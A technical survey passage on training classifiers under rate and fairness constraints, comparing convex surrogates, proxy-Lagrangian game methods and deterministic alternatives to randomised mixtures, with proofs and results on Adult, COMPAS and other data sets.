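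Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, studied Neyman and Pearson's problem of missing as few positives as possible while keeping the false-positive rate at or below α. Their model is a weighted vote. It takes a weighted average s of the scores of M simple classifiers, which lie between −1 and 1, and accepts a case if s is at least zero. The vote uses all M classifiers on every case, whereas a randomised mixture draws one. The false-positive rate is the average, over the negative cases, of an indicator that equals 1 when s ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Rigollet and Tong replace this indicator with a convex, non-decreasing function φ that equals 1 at s = 0, such as the hinge max(0, 1 + s), the logit log₂(1 + eˢ) or the exponential eˢ. These functions are never below the indicator, so if the average of φ over the negative cases is at most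 α, so is the false-positive rate.

Some choices of φ make a 10% cap impossible to meet. Because scores cannot go below −1, the logit is never less than 0.45 and the exponential never less than 0.37, whereas the hinge can fall to zero. A steeper exponential such as e³ˢ can fall to 0.05, but its Lipschitz constant is about 60, compared with 2.7 for eˢ, which weakens the bounds that depend on it.

*Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) points out a different drawback of the hinge, which is that it has no upper limit. One case with a score of 9 adds as much to the average as ten cases with a score of 0, although it is only one acceptance. The paper instead uses a ramp, which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The ramp follows the real rate more closely, but it is not convex.

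Zafar and colleagues went the other way in 2017 and limited the covariance between group membership and the score. If a share p of the population is in group 1, this covariance equals

p(1 − p) × (mean score in group 1 − mean score in group 2),

so a limit on it is a limit on the gap in mean scores. For a linear model this is a linear constraint on the parameters, which is about as easy as a constraint can be. In effect the method replaces the indicator with s itself, and Donini and colleagues made the same substitution in 2018, according to Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*. In another paper of 2017, Zafar and colleagues used min(0, s), which leads to a non-convex constraint and needs a special procedure. Padh and colleagues themselves propose tanh(c × max(0, s)). It approaches the indicator as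 c grows, but its gradient becomes less useful, and it is not convex either.

| Work | Replacement for the indicator | Convex in s | Never below the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigollet and Tong | max(0, 1 + s), log₂(1 + eˢ) or eˢ | yes | yes |
| Goh and colleagues | ramp from 0 to 1 | no | no, if centred at s = 0 |
| Zafar and colleagues (covariance), Donini and colleagues | s | yes | no |
| Zafar and colleagues (second method) | min(0, s) | no | no |
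| Padh and colleagues | tanh(c × max(0, s)) | no | no |

### Four steps from gradient descent to a compliant model

The proof uses the same game as before, except that the learner takes gradient steps instead of calling an oracle. Let f(θ) be the convex loss, g(θ) ≤ 0 the real constraint and g̃(θ) ≤ 0 its convex surrogate. The parameters θ range over a convex set of diameter D, and the multiplier stays between 0 and R. After T rounds, the learner returns the averaged model θ̄, whose parameters are the mean of the iterates.

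**Step 1: Lipschitz losses keep regret low.** If f and g̃ have a Lipschitz constant of at most b, their gradients are no longer than b. (Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, proves that the two conditions are equivalent for convex functions.) The gradient of the Lagrangian is then no longer than G = (1 + R)b. Compare the learner with any fixed alternative θ′, and let rₜ be how much worse the learner does than θ′ in round t. By convexity, a gradient step of size η changes the squared distance to θ′ by at most

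−2ηrₜ + η²G².

So when the learner does much worse than θ′, the step moves it closer to θ′. The squared distance starts at D² or less and cannot fall below zero. Adding up the rounds therefore gives

total regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With η = D/(G√T), the regret per round is at most DG/√T. The constraint player also takes gradient steps, and its gradient is the value of the constraint. If the constraint's absolute value never exceeds B, the constraint player's regret per round is at most RB/√T. Let ε be the sum of the two bounds.

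**Step 2: low regret keeps the average violation small.** Players with low regret are near an equilibrium, so the earlier bound v ≤ ε/(R − ‖λ̄‖) applies, where v is the average of g̃ over the iterates. Limiting ‖λ̄‖ now requires some model to satisfy the surrogate constraint g̃ ≤ 0 by a positive margin.

**Step 3. Convexity extends the bound to the averaged model.** A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function (Jensen's inequality), so g̃(θ̄) ≤ v. For the same reason, f(θ̄) is within ε of the best loss any surrogate-feasible model can reach.

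**Step 4: a surrogate above the real constraint passes the bound on.** If g(θ) ≤ g̃(θ) for every θ, then

g(θ̄) ≤ g̃(θ̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ g̃(θₜ) ≤ ε/(R − ‖λ̄‖),

and the right-hand side shrinks as 1/√T.

Suppose a linear model's weights and features both have length at most 1, and the loss and the constraint both use the hinge. Then D = 2 and b = 1. If the cap on false positives is 10% and some model has an average hinge of 5% on the negative cases, the margin is 0.05. The loss lies between 0 and 2, which limits ‖λ̄‖ to (ε + 2)/0.05, or a little over 40, so R = 80 is large enough. With B = 2, ε is at most (2 × 81 + 80 × 2)/√T = 322/√T. After a million steps, the averaged model's false-positive rate exceeds the cap by at most one percentage point. The guarantee on its loss is loose, since the loss could still be 0.32 above the best. But a gradient step on a linear model takes little compute, while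 each round of the exact method trains a whole classifier.

Each missing property breaks specific steps of the argument. Without a Lipschitz constant, one huge gradient can move the learner far from a good solution, and step 1 fails. Without a margin, nothing limits the averaged multiplier, and step 2 fails. Without convexity, steps 1 and 3 both fail, because the slope at one point is not a reliable guide to distant alternatives and Jensen's inequality does not hold. If the surrogate dips below the real constraint, only step 4 fails. Training still converges normally and every surrogate limit holds, so someone has to count the model's decisions to notice the failure. A surrogate far above the real constraint is safe but strict, and Cotter and colleagues found that hinge constraints could leave a model well inside its limit but less accurate.

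### Why averaging parameters is unsafe without convexity

Suppose two linear models score each case on two features, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). There are two cases, (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and at most 50% of cases may be accepted.

| Model | Score for (3, −1) | Score for (−1, 3) | Accepted | Average hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | −1 | 50% | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 3 | 50% | 2 |
| Averaged model (½, ½) | 1 | 1 | 100% | 2 |

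Each original model meets the limit, and an equal mixture of them meets it in expectation. But the model with their averaged weights accepts both cases and exceeds the limit. The scores are linear in the weights, but the acceptance rate is not convex in them, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to the rate.

The last column shows why this example does not contradict the four-step proof. Both original models have an average hinge of 2, above the 0.5 that the hinge constraint would allow, so training with that constraint would not have produced them. If both had met the constraint, the averaged model would have met it too.

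Even the hinge does not give this protection for a neural network. A small network could have a score for some case that is the product of two parameters, u × v. The settings (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both give a score of −3, so both networks refuse the case and the hinge is zero. Averaging the parameters gives (1, 1) and a score of 1, so the averaged network accepts the case. A mixture of the two networks would still refuse it. Keeping the iterates as a mixture therefore makes step 3 valid, but not step 1, because gradient descent has no general regret bound on a non-convex loss.

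### How the Lipschitz condition carries a guarantee to the population

A model can meet a limit on its training sample and break it on the population. Rigollet and Tong deal with this by tightening the cap from α to α − κ/√n, where n is the number of negative examples and

κ = 4√2 × b × √log(2M/δ).

Any weighted vote whose average surrogate on the sample meets the tightened cap has a population false-positive rate of at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ.

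Rigollet and Tong have to show that the sample and population averages of φ are close for every possible vote at once. Because φ changes by at most b per unit of score, they can replace φ with the scores, which multiplies the bound by a factor proportional to b. The scores are linear in the voting weights, so the worst case is always one of the M original classifiers, and only M averages need checking. This argument doesn't work for the indicator, which has no Lipschitz constant, although the complexity of a family of classifiers can be measured in other ways.

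The guarantee requires a lot of data. With the hinge, 100 base classifiers and 95% confidence, κ is about 16.3. For a 10% cap, the tightened cap is below zero until there are about 26,500 negative examples, and it reaches 5% at about 106,000.

Tightening a cap can also worsen the objective, and Rigollet and Tong argue that convexity limits this effect. Suppose one base classifier refuses everyone and the other accepts a random share α of both classes. Every weighted vote between them behaves like one or the other. A cap of α lets the vote accept that share, but any lower cap forces it to refuse everyone, so the share of positives it misses jumps from 1 − α to 1, however much data there is. With a continuous convex surrogate, tightening the cap by ν raises the best surrogate loss by at most φ(1) × ν/(ν₀ − ν), where ν₀ is the margin. This bound goes to zero as ν does.

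The example shows a problem with exact constraints on a single vote that a mixture avoids. Using the accepting classifier 99% of the time, and refusing otherwise, lowers the false-positive and true-positive rates by 1% of their values. Neyman and Pearson's optimal test randomises in the same way for cases exactly at its threshold. The bound on lost performance compares the result only with other models that meet the surrogate limit. Rigollet and Tong do not establish how much better a model that meets only the real limit could be.

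### Surrogates that bound the rate and surrogates that follow it

The hinge works well for a cap on false positives, which is a limit in one direction. Equal acceptance rates need a limit in both directions, which causes a serious problem for step 4.

The acceptance rate in group 1 is at most the average of max(0, 1 + s) over that group. The refusal rate in group 2 is at most the average of max(0, 1 − s) over that group. The gap in favour of group 1 is therefore at most

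U₁ = avg₁ max(0, 1 + s) + avg₂ max(0, 1 − s) − 1.

Swapping the groups gives a bound U₂ on the gap in favour of group 2. But max(0, 1 + s) + max(0, 1 − s) is at least 2 for every score s, so U₁ + U₂ is at least 2, and at least one of the bounds is 1 or more, which is 100 percentage points. No model can bring both bounds below 5 points, even one that refuses everyone and so has no gap. The logit and the exponential fail in the same way, because any convex φ with φ(0) ≥ 1 satisfies φ(s) + φ(−s) ≥ 2.

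*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (Olfat and Aswani, 2017) derives a linear constraint that has this problem. If scores s lie between −M and M, the indicator is at least s/M and at most 1 + s/M. Using these bounds to guarantee an acceptance gap of at most Δ requires the difference in mean scores to lie between −d and d, where d = M(Δ − 1). With M = 1 and Δ = 0.05, d is −0.95, so the difference would have to be at least 0.95 and at most −0.95, which is impossible. The paper treats d as a setting to tune, so it can be positive. The constraint is then feasible and matches the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, but it no longer bounds the acceptance gap.

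Acceptance rates can differ widely between groups even when the covariance is zero. Suppose the scores in group 1 are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and those in group 2 are 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both means are zero, so the covariance is zero, but the model accepts 25% of group 1 and 75% of group 2. Olfat and Aswani call the linear constraint "fairly weak" and add a non-convex constraint that also makes the variance of the scores similar across groups.

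Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, also give an example of the opposite error. A classifier with no acceptance gap has a surrogate gap of 0.5, so the constraint would exclude it. They try to relate the surrogate to the real gap using G, the largest real gap any classifier could produce. For example, if 51% of men and 48% of women have high grades, and the classifier sees only grades, G is 3 points. If G is within the limit, no constraint is needed; otherwise, their theorem converts a surrogate gap into a bound on the real one.

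For the hinge, the conversion subtracts 1 − G from both U₁ and U₂, which gives a tighter bound in one direction. The two corrected bounds still add up to at least 2G, so the larger is at least G. Every classifier already has a gap of at most G, so the corrected hinge adds nothing as a two-sided guarantee.

### Recent solvers and the COMPAS test

The convex problem can now be solved well. *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) presents a solver for convex problems with convex constraints that works without knowing the size of the multipliers or the curvature of the problem in advance. The solver penalises the worst violation, adjusts its estimates as it runs, and produces a certificate that bounds the violation and the distance from the best objective. The certificate is reliable only if those estimates are right. In a synthetic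 test with 10,000 constraints, 100 of them binding, the solver stopped with a certificate below 10⁻⁶ when the actual error was 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Lin and Zhang also tested the solver on COMPAS, with 4,115 records for the loss and 3,099 for the constraints. The original constraint clips 0.5 + s to the range from 0 to 1 and requires each group's average clipped score to be at least 90% of the other's. This constraint is not convex, so they replaced the clipped score with either max(0, 0.5 + s) or the smooth function log₄(1 + eˢ). On both versions, the solver came within 10⁻⁶ of the optimum and of feasibility, and needed fewer gradient evaluations than an earlier parameter-free method. Lin and Zhang did not measure the acceptance rates of the resulting classifiers.

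Those rates could be very unequal. If everyone in one group has a score of 0.01 and everyone in the other has −0.01, the average clipped scores are 0.51 and 0.49, and both surrogate constraints hold. But a classifier that accepts whenever s ≥ 0 would accept everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

If the system accepts each person with a probability equal to the clipped score, the version with max(0, 0.5 + s) guarantees that the groups' expected acceptance rates are within the 90% ratio, because the surrogate is never below that probability. Both directions can hold at once because the surrogate only has to be ½ at s = 0, rather than 1. But the lender would again be making each decision at random, which a single model was supposed to avoid. The smooth version lacks this guarantee because it is about 0.70 at s = 0.5, where the clipped score is 1.

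## Use the surrogate for the gradient and the real constraint for the multipliers

In the exact method, both players use the real constraint, and the learner needs an oracle because a rate has no useful gradient. In the surrogate method, both players use the surrogate, so training enforces a different limit from the real one. Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the learner needs a gradient, because it improves the model using how a constraint responds to small changes in the parameters. The constraint player updates the multipliers using only the current model's distance from the limit, which it can find by counting decisions. The learner can therefore use a surrogate while the constraint player uses the real rate. Cotter and colleagues use the term "proxy constraint" for a surrogate that only one player uses.

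In the earlier example, ten applicants have evenly spaced scores, the acceptance threshold is t, and the limit is 40%. If the surrogate is the average of the hinge max(0, 1 + 10 × (score − t)), then at t = 0.56 the model accepts four people, which meets the limit, but the average hinge is 1.45. To bring that average down to 0.4, the learner would have to raise t to about 0.82, where the model accepts only two people. If the constraint player counts acceptances instead, it stops raising the multiplier as soon as the model accepts only four. The learner still follows the slope of the hinge, which gives the right direction for changing t even though the hinge's value is far higher than the acceptance rate.

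### Two objectives instead of one

Let f(θ) be the loss, gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 the m real constraints, and g̃ᵢ(θ) their proxies, with g̃ᵢ(θ) ≥ gᵢ(θ). The constraint player now chooses a weight λ₀ for the loss as well as a weight λᵢ for each constraint. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

The learner minimises λ₀ f(θ) + Σ λᵢ g̃ᵢ(θ).

The constraint player maximises Σ λᵢ gᵢ(θ).

The ratio λᵢ/λ₀ corresponds to the multiplier in earlier sections. For example, the lender's multiplier of 0.4 becomes λ₀ = 0.71 and λ₁ = 0.29. Weight on the loss contributes zero to the constraint player's objective, so the player should put all its weight there when the model satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and none there when the model violates a constraint.

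Cotter and colleagues call this pair of objectives the proxy-Lagrangian. The game is no longer zero-sum, because one player can gain without the other losing. If the learner raises t from 0.56 to 0.60, the hinge falls and the learner gains, but the model still accepts four people, so the constraint player loses nothing. Finding an equilibrium of such a game is much harder, and nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker condition, which simple updates can reach, is enough.

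### The updates

The learner takes ordinary gradient steps. The constraint player keeps a square matrix M with one row and one column for the loss and for each constraint. The entries are non-negative and each column sums to 1, so column j can be read as a rule for redistributing any weight on item j. All entries start equal. Each round has four steps.

1. Find weights λ that the redistribution leaves unchanged, so that Mλ = λ. These weights are the matrix's stationary distribution.
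2. Count the current model's decisions, on the whole data set or a random batch, to get the real values gᵢ.
3. Move the parameters a small step down the gradient of the learner's objective, which contains the proxies.
4. Multiply the entry in row i and column j of M by exp(η × gᵢ × λⱼ), where η is a step size and the loss counts as having g₀ = 0. Then rescale each column so that it adds up to 1.

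With one constraint, both weights start at 0.5. If the model violates the constraint by 0.15 and η = 2, the entries in the constraint's row grow by a factor of exp(0.15), or 1.16. After rescaling, the weights are 0.54 for the constraint and 0.46 for the loss.

### Why ordinary regret is not enough

The constraint player uses the matrix to keep its swap regret low. Ordinary regret compares a player with the best fixed choice of weights. Swap regret compares it with the best fixed rule for moving weight, such as moving any weight on the loss to constraint 1. Moving all the weight to the same place is one such rule, so low swap regret implies low ordinary regret, but not the reverse.

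Suppose there are two constraints, and training alternates between two models.

| Round | Item with all the weight | Violation of constraint 1 | Violation of constraint 2 | Constraint player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd (model A) | Loss | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Even (model B) | Constraint 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The constraint player's average payoff is 0.05. Putting all the weight on constraint 1 throughout, or all of it on constraint 2, would also have given 0.05, and putting it all on the loss would have given 0, so the player's ordinary regret is zero. Yet an equal mixture of A and B violates both constraints by 0.05, and A alone violates constraint 1 by 0.10.

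The learner can have zero regret as well. Suppose A and B both have a loss of 0.10 and a proxy value of 0.10 for constraint 2. The only other model, C, has a loss of 0.25 and satisfies both proxy constraints with 0.05 to spare. Playing any one of the three throughout would have given the learner an objective value of 0.10 a round, the same as it actually got. This is possible because A's proxy value for constraint 2 is 0.10 while its real violation is zero. If the learner's objective had used the real constraint, playing A throughout would have given only 0.05 a round, and the learner would have had regret.

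The problem shows up in the constraint player's swap regret, which is 0.05 a round because moving the weight from the loss to constraint 1 would have earned the player 0.10 in every odd round. With a single constraint this distinction doesn't matter, because weight taken off the loss can only go to that constraint.

### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Theorem 2 in Cotter and colleagues applies to a weighted mixture of the iterates. The probability of each iterate is proportional to λ₀ in its round, so models from rounds in which the constraint player was worried about violations count for little. Let λ̄₀ be the average of λ₀ over all rounds, ε_θ the learner's regret per round, and ε_λ the constraint player's swap regret per round. Then the mixture's expected violation of every real constraint is at most

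ε_λ / λ̄₀,

and its expected loss is at most

(lowest loss of any model that meets all the proxy constraints) + (ε_θ + ε_λ) / λ̄₀.

The first bound follows from the definition of swap regret. Moving all weight from the loss to constraint i would add λ₀ × gᵢ to the constraint player's payoff in each round, and swap regret limits the average of these additions to at most ε_λ. Dividing that average by λ̄₀ gives the mixture's expected violation of constraint i, which is therefore at most ε_λ/λ̄₀. In the example above, the bound is 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, and the weighted mixture, which consists only of A, violates constraint 1 by exactly that amount.

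The second bound uses the constraint player's option of moving all weight to the loss, which would give it a payoff of zero. Its swap regret is low, so its actual payoff averaged at least −ε_λ. The proxies are never below the real constraints, so the proxy terms in the learner's objective also averaged at least −ε_λ. For a fixed model that meets the proxies, those terms would have been zero or less. The learner's average objective was at most ε_θ above that model's, so its weighted loss can have been higher by at most ε_θ + ε_λ.

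Both bounds are useless if λ̄₀ is close to zero, so the theorem again needs a margin. If some model meets every proxy constraint by at least γ, and B is the range of the loss, then

λ̄₀ ≥ (γ − ε_θ − ε_λ) / (γ + B).

With γ = 0.05, B = 2 and very small regrets, λ̄₀ is at least 0.024. The violation could then be up to 41 times the swap regret.

Gradient steps give the learner low regret if the loss and the proxies are convex. The real constraints need not be convex or even continuous, which is a clear advance on the four-step proof for surrogates. For a neural network, the proof again requires an oracle. Cotter and colleagues suggest taking gradient steps anyway and hoping that some of the iterates are good.

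### The gap in the comparison

The theorem guarantees that the mixture nearly meets the real limits, but it compares the mixture's loss only with that of models that meet the proxies. In the example with ten applicants, the mixture may accept 40% of them, but the theorem only guarantees that its loss is close to the best achievable with t at 0.82 or above, where the model accepts at most 20%. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that the overall guarantee is no better than if both players had used the surrogate. They defend the method by arguing that more models meet the real constraints than meet the proxies, which gives training more room to find a good one. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested by experiment.

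The guarantee can be lost when an acceptance gap is limited in both directions. As the previous section showed, no model can meet both hinge bounds, so there is no model to compare the loss with and no margin to keep λ̄₀ away from zero. The bound on the real violation still holds, and a user can compute λ̄₀ after training to check whether it is large enough for that bound to be useful.

### The Adult experiment

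Cotter and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census data, using a one-sided form of equal opportunity as the constraints. Among people who earn more than $50,000 a year, the model had to correctly classify women, men, black people and white people each at no less than 95% of the overall rate.

They trained linear models on 120 yes-or-no features. They held out a fifth of the 32,561 training records to choose the step sizes and tested on a separate 16,281 records. They used the hinge for both the loss and the constraint surrogate. Each constrained run took 5,000 steps on batches of 100 records and saved a model every 50 steps. They evaluated a mixture of all 100 saved models and a mixture of three that a linear program selected on the training data. The table shows test error and each group's recognition rate as a percentage of the overall rate.

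| Method | Models | Test error | Women | Men | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 1 | 14.2% | 89.5% | 102% | 81.6% | 101% |
| Surrogate for both players | 100 | 16.3% | 114% | 97.5% | 126% | 99.8% |
| Surrogate for both players, selected | 3 | 15.5% | 106% | 99.0% | 111% | 101% |
| Proxies | 100 | 14.4% | 94.1% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Proxies, selected | 3 | 14.2% | 94.4% | 101% | 94.9% | 100% |

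The unconstrained model recognised black high earners at 81.6% of the overall rate. Using the surrogate for both players overshot to 126% and added 2.1 points of error. The proxies brought the worst-served groups almost exactly to the limit, and the selected mixture had the same error as the unconstrained model. This mixture met all four limits on the training data but narrowly missed the limits for women and black people on the test data. The surrogate's mixtures were far enough inside the limits to meet them on both datasets.

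Theorem 2 explains little of this success. With four constraints whose values are at most 1, its bound on the swap regret after 5,000 steps is 0.88 at 95% confidence, so it allows a violation of at least 88 percentage points. The comparison with models that meet the proxies also fails here. Among people with high incomes, let s be the score. If the hinges are true upper bounds, as the theorem requires, the proxy constraint for group k is

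0.95 × avg max(0, 1 + s) + avgₖ max(0, 1 − s) − 1 ≤ 0,

where the first average covers everyone and the second covers group k. Women and men together make up everyone, so the average of their two constraints, weighted by group size, contains both hinges averaged over the same people. The hinges add up to at least 2 for any score, which makes that average at least 0.95 × 2 − 1 = 0.9. No model can therefore meet the proxies for both women and men. The good results are evidence about how the updates behave in practice, and the theorem would have allowed much worse ones.

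### Seven data sets and a simpler update

Cotter and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, using three public data sets and four from Google. They included a simpler version of the method, in which the constraint player still counts real decisions but updates ordinary multipliers by gradient steps. These updates keep only the player's ordinary regret low. The table gives test error and the worst test violation, in percentage points, for mixtures selected by the linear program.

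| Data set | No constraints | Surrogate for both players | Proxies, swap regret | Proxies, ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4%, 1.5 | 9.5%, none | 9.5%, 0.2 | 9.5%, none |
| Adult | 14.3%, 5.6 | 14.4%, 0.3 | 14.3%, 5.6 | 14.3%, 0.6 |
| COMPAS | 31.1%, 10.8 | 36.8%, 2.8 | 31.7%, 1.1 | 31.5%, 1.5 |
| Matching business listings | 15.2%, 23.6 | 25.4%, 2.8 | 19.8%, 9.0 | 20.6%, 7.5 |
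| Recognising map searches | 31.0%, 3.2 | 31.2%, 3.1 | 30.0%, 1.8 | 31.0%, 2.3 |
| Filtering search results | 27.6%, 32.3 | 33.7%, none | 32.4%, 1.3 | 32.4%, 0.7 |

The seventh data set had its constraint on a fixed set of expert-labelled examples, and all three selected mixtures complied.

The Adult result is a reason to be cautious about the first experiment. With the same limits but a different split of the data, the proxies with swap regret violated the limits on the test set as badly as the unconstrained model did. The selected surrogate mixture nearly complied and added about a tenth of a point of error, compared with 1.3 points in the first experiment. The data contained few black high earners (345 in the training set, 42 in the validation set and 179 in the test set), so the measured rate for that group could easily change from one sample to another.

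On the training data, the proxy version with ordinary regret had lower error than the surrogate on six of the seven data sets and never had a larger violation. On the test data, the proxies did clearly better on COMPAS and map searches. For business listings, they lowered error by about five points but violated the limits by several points more, and search filtering showed a smaller trade-off of the same kind. Cotter and colleagues called the question of whether proxies give better solutions in practice "inconclusive". A model trained to sit exactly at a limit has no buffer when the data change, and they advised users to add some slack to their constraints. In separate work, they gave the two players different data to improve compliance on new cases.

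Minimising swap regret mattered less in practice than in the proof. The simpler version, which doesn't do this, usually had slightly smaller test violations and slightly higher error, and was clearly worse only on map searches. Cotter and colleagues found no evidence that the extra complexity was worthwhile.

They also compared mixtures with the best single iterate. They ranked the iterates by loss and by worst violation, scored each by the worse of its two ranks, and kept the one with the best score. A single model chosen this way often did as well as a mixture. On Adult, the simpler version's best iterate met every limit on the test data with 14.3% error. Taking the last iterate was riskier, because on COMPAS the error and the violations kept oscillating during training. They advised practitioners to use either the full method with a selected mixture or the simpler version with its best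 iterate, and to avoid giving the surrogate to both players. The single model is easier to store and test, but has no guarantee.

### Software

Cotter and colleagues first released their code as part of TensorFlow, and later work used it as a separate library, TensorFlow Constrained Optimization. FairGBM applies the proxy-Lagrangian to boosted decision trees.

Cooper, a library for constrained training in PyTorch, lets a user supply two values for each constraint. It uses one value, which must have a gradient, to update the model, and the other, called the strict violation, to update the multiplier. If the user supplies only one value, Cooper uses it for both updates.

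Cooper's tutorial *Linear classification with rate constraints* demonstrates the effect on 400 synthetic points in two equal classes. A linear classifier has to label at least 70% of the points blue, and the surrogate is the average predicted probability of blue. Without the constraint, the classifier labelled 50% blue. When the gradient and the multiplier update both used the surrogate, it labelled 66% blue, because the average probability can be 70% with fewer than 70% of the points on the blue side of the boundary. When the multiplier update used the real count instead, the classifier labelled 70% blue.

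The example also shows that everyday use can fall well outside the conditions of Theorem 2. The proxy is an average probability, which is not an upper bound on the real violation, the multiplier follows ordinary gradient steps, and the user keeps the final model instead of a mixture. The code runs with any proxy that points the learner in a useful direction, but the theorem then guarantees nothing about the result.

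### Limits that are not linear in the rates

Some requirements combine several rates in a non-linear formula. One common measure for data with few positive cases is 1 − √(TPR × TNR), where TPR and TNR are the shares of positives and negatives that the model classifies correctly. A convex surrogate for this formula would need concave lower bounds on both rates. For some parameters, any useful such bound falls below zero, and the square root may then be undefined.

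*Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium* (Narasimhan, Cotter and Gupta, 2019) avoids this by adding a variable for each rate and a third player who chooses these variables. The formula applies only to the new variables, and extra constraints tie them to the real rates. The third player's problem is smooth and convex, so that player can compute its best response exactly. The learner takes gradient steps on surrogates for the rates, and the constraint player compares the variables with the real rates. Surrogate values never enter the formula, so it stays well defined.

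Their analysis also settles a question that Cotter and colleagues had left open, which is whether ordinary regret can be enough if the rules of the game change slightly. Give the loss a fixed weight of 1 and let the multipliers add up to at most κ. For linear limits, suppose the mixture violates a limit by v. Putting all of κ on that limit would earn the constraint player κ × v, and its regret bounds how far this can exceed what it actually earned. The learner's regret, measured against any model that meets the proxies, limits those earnings to roughly the range of the loss. So

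v ≤ (range of the loss + both players' regret) / κ,

and the violation shrinks if κ grows during a longer run. But a larger κ also increases both players' regret, which weakens the bound on the loss. Narasimhan and colleagues let κ grow as a power of the number of steps T. If κ grows as T^¼, the violation and the excess loss both shrink as T^−¼, compared with T^−½ for swap regret. Reducing the bounds tenfold then takes 10,000 times as many steps instead of 100 times. The comparison is still only with models that meet the proxies.

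Narasimhan and colleagues offer two algorithms for requirements that add or subtract ratios of rates, such as equal precision across groups, but neither has a convergence guarantee. Precision is the share of accepted people who belong in the positive class, so its denominator, the number of people accepted, changes with the model.

They tested the version with a guarantee on six data sets, using linear models and TensorFlow Constrained Optimization. They aimed to bring each group's acceptance rate close to the overall share of positives, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. They allowed a relative increase in error of at most 10% over training without the fairness goal. On Adult, the divergence was 0.114 for ordinary training, 0.071 with surrogates for both players and 0.014 with proxies. On the data about crime in US communities, the figures were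 0.224, 0.158 and 0.094, in the same order. For law students, the surrogates did better on both divergence and error, with a divergence of 0.040 and an error increase of 9%, against 0.054 and 12% for the proxies. On Wikipedia comments, the surrogates reached a lower divergence than the proxies, 0.083 against 0.133, but raised the error by 18%, well over the limit, against 9% for the proxies.

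## Make the model rich enough that no mixture is needed

A lender that mixes models A and B leaves each decision partly to chance. It could instead split its applicants, always using A for some and B for the rest. With the right split, this deterministic rule has the same acceptance rates and error as the mixture. Chamon and colleagues build on this idea to argue that a flexible enough model, such as a large neural network, can come close to any such rule, so a single trained model can do nearly as well as the best mixture.

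### Splitting the applicants instead of drawing a model

The lender's mixture used A with probability ¼. Suppose the lender instead uses A for everyone whose income ends in 00 to 24 cents, and B for everyone else. If those digits are unrelated to repayment, group and either model's decisions, A handles a representative quarter of the applicants. The gap is then 5 points and the error 16%, as before. The same application now always gets the same answer, but choosing the model by the cents in someone's income is hardly more justified than choosing it by a coin toss.

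Few data sets have such a convenient feature, but a suitable split still exists if the data are non-atomic, meaning that no single combination of features has positive probability. For any fraction, Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees a set of applicants that contains exactly that fraction of every relevant total at once, such as A's errors, A's acceptances in each group, and the same totals for B. Using one function on this set and another elsewhere is called splicing. A class of functions is decomposable if it contains every splice of its members.

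The duality gap measures what a lender loses by not mixing. Each multiplier has a lowest Lagrangian value among the single models, and the dual value is the highest of these over all multipliers. For the lender it is 0.16, at a multiplier of 0.4. The best feasible single model, B, has an error of 0.18, so the duality gap is 0.02. Adding the spliced rule to the lender's models closes the gap, because the best feasible single model then has an error of 0.16.

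Chamon and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over a decomposable class of functions, given non-atomic data and some margin, even if the losses are not convex. If the losses are convex in the model's output, as squared error is, splicing isn't needed, because averaging two models' outputs for each case does at least as well as drawing one of the models at random.

### What near-PACC learnability means

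A real model has finitely many parameters and learns from a sample, so it can only approximate the ideal function. Chamon and colleagues define what counts as close enough by extending a standard notion from learning theory, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, to problems with constraints. Let P* be the lowest expected loss of any model in the class that meets the limits. The class is near-PACC learnable if there is a fixed tolerance ε₀ and an algorithm that, for any ε and δ above zero and any populations, needs only finitely many examples to find a model that with probability 1 − δ satisfies

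|E₀(ℓ₀) − P*| ≤ ε₀ + ε, and

Eᵢ(ℓᵢ) ≤ cᵢ + ε for every limit i.

The second C in PACC stands for "constrained". More data can make ε as small as desired but cannot reduce ε₀, which depends on how well the class approximates the ideal functions. The tolerance ε₀ applies only to the loss, so the excess over each limit must shrink to zero as the data grow. If ε₀ is zero, the class is PACC learnable. If ε₀ is as large as the range of the loss, the first condition always holds and the definition only requires compliance with the limits.

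Minimising the sample loss subject to the sample constraints can fail this test even with unlimited data. Chamon and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem on the sample. They find the best multipliers and a model that minimises the Lagrangian at those multipliers.

### What the assumptions rule out

Their main result, Theorem 1, needs the first four assumptions below, and also the last two if the losses are not convex in the model's output. The convex hull of the models is the set of all weighted averages of their outputs, together with the limits of such averages.

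| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Each loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most M | Real rates, which jump when a score crosses the threshold |
| Sample averages are within ζ of population averages for all models at once | Models that can memorise any sample |
| Every function in the convex hull is within ν, on average, of some model | Small or rigid networks |
| Some model meets every limit with Mν + ξ to spare, and some model meets every limit on the sample with ξ to spare | Exact equality, and limits that models can only just meet |
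| There are finitely many labels, and the features are non-atomic for each label | Data with only categorical features |
| The convex hull is decomposable | Linear models, because a splice of two linear functions is rarely linear |

Most fairness data sets violate the non-atomic assumption. For example, the yes-or-no features that Cotter and colleagues used for Adult allow only finitely many combinations. If 10% of applicants have the same features, any deterministic rule must accept all of them or none, while a mixture can accept some of them.

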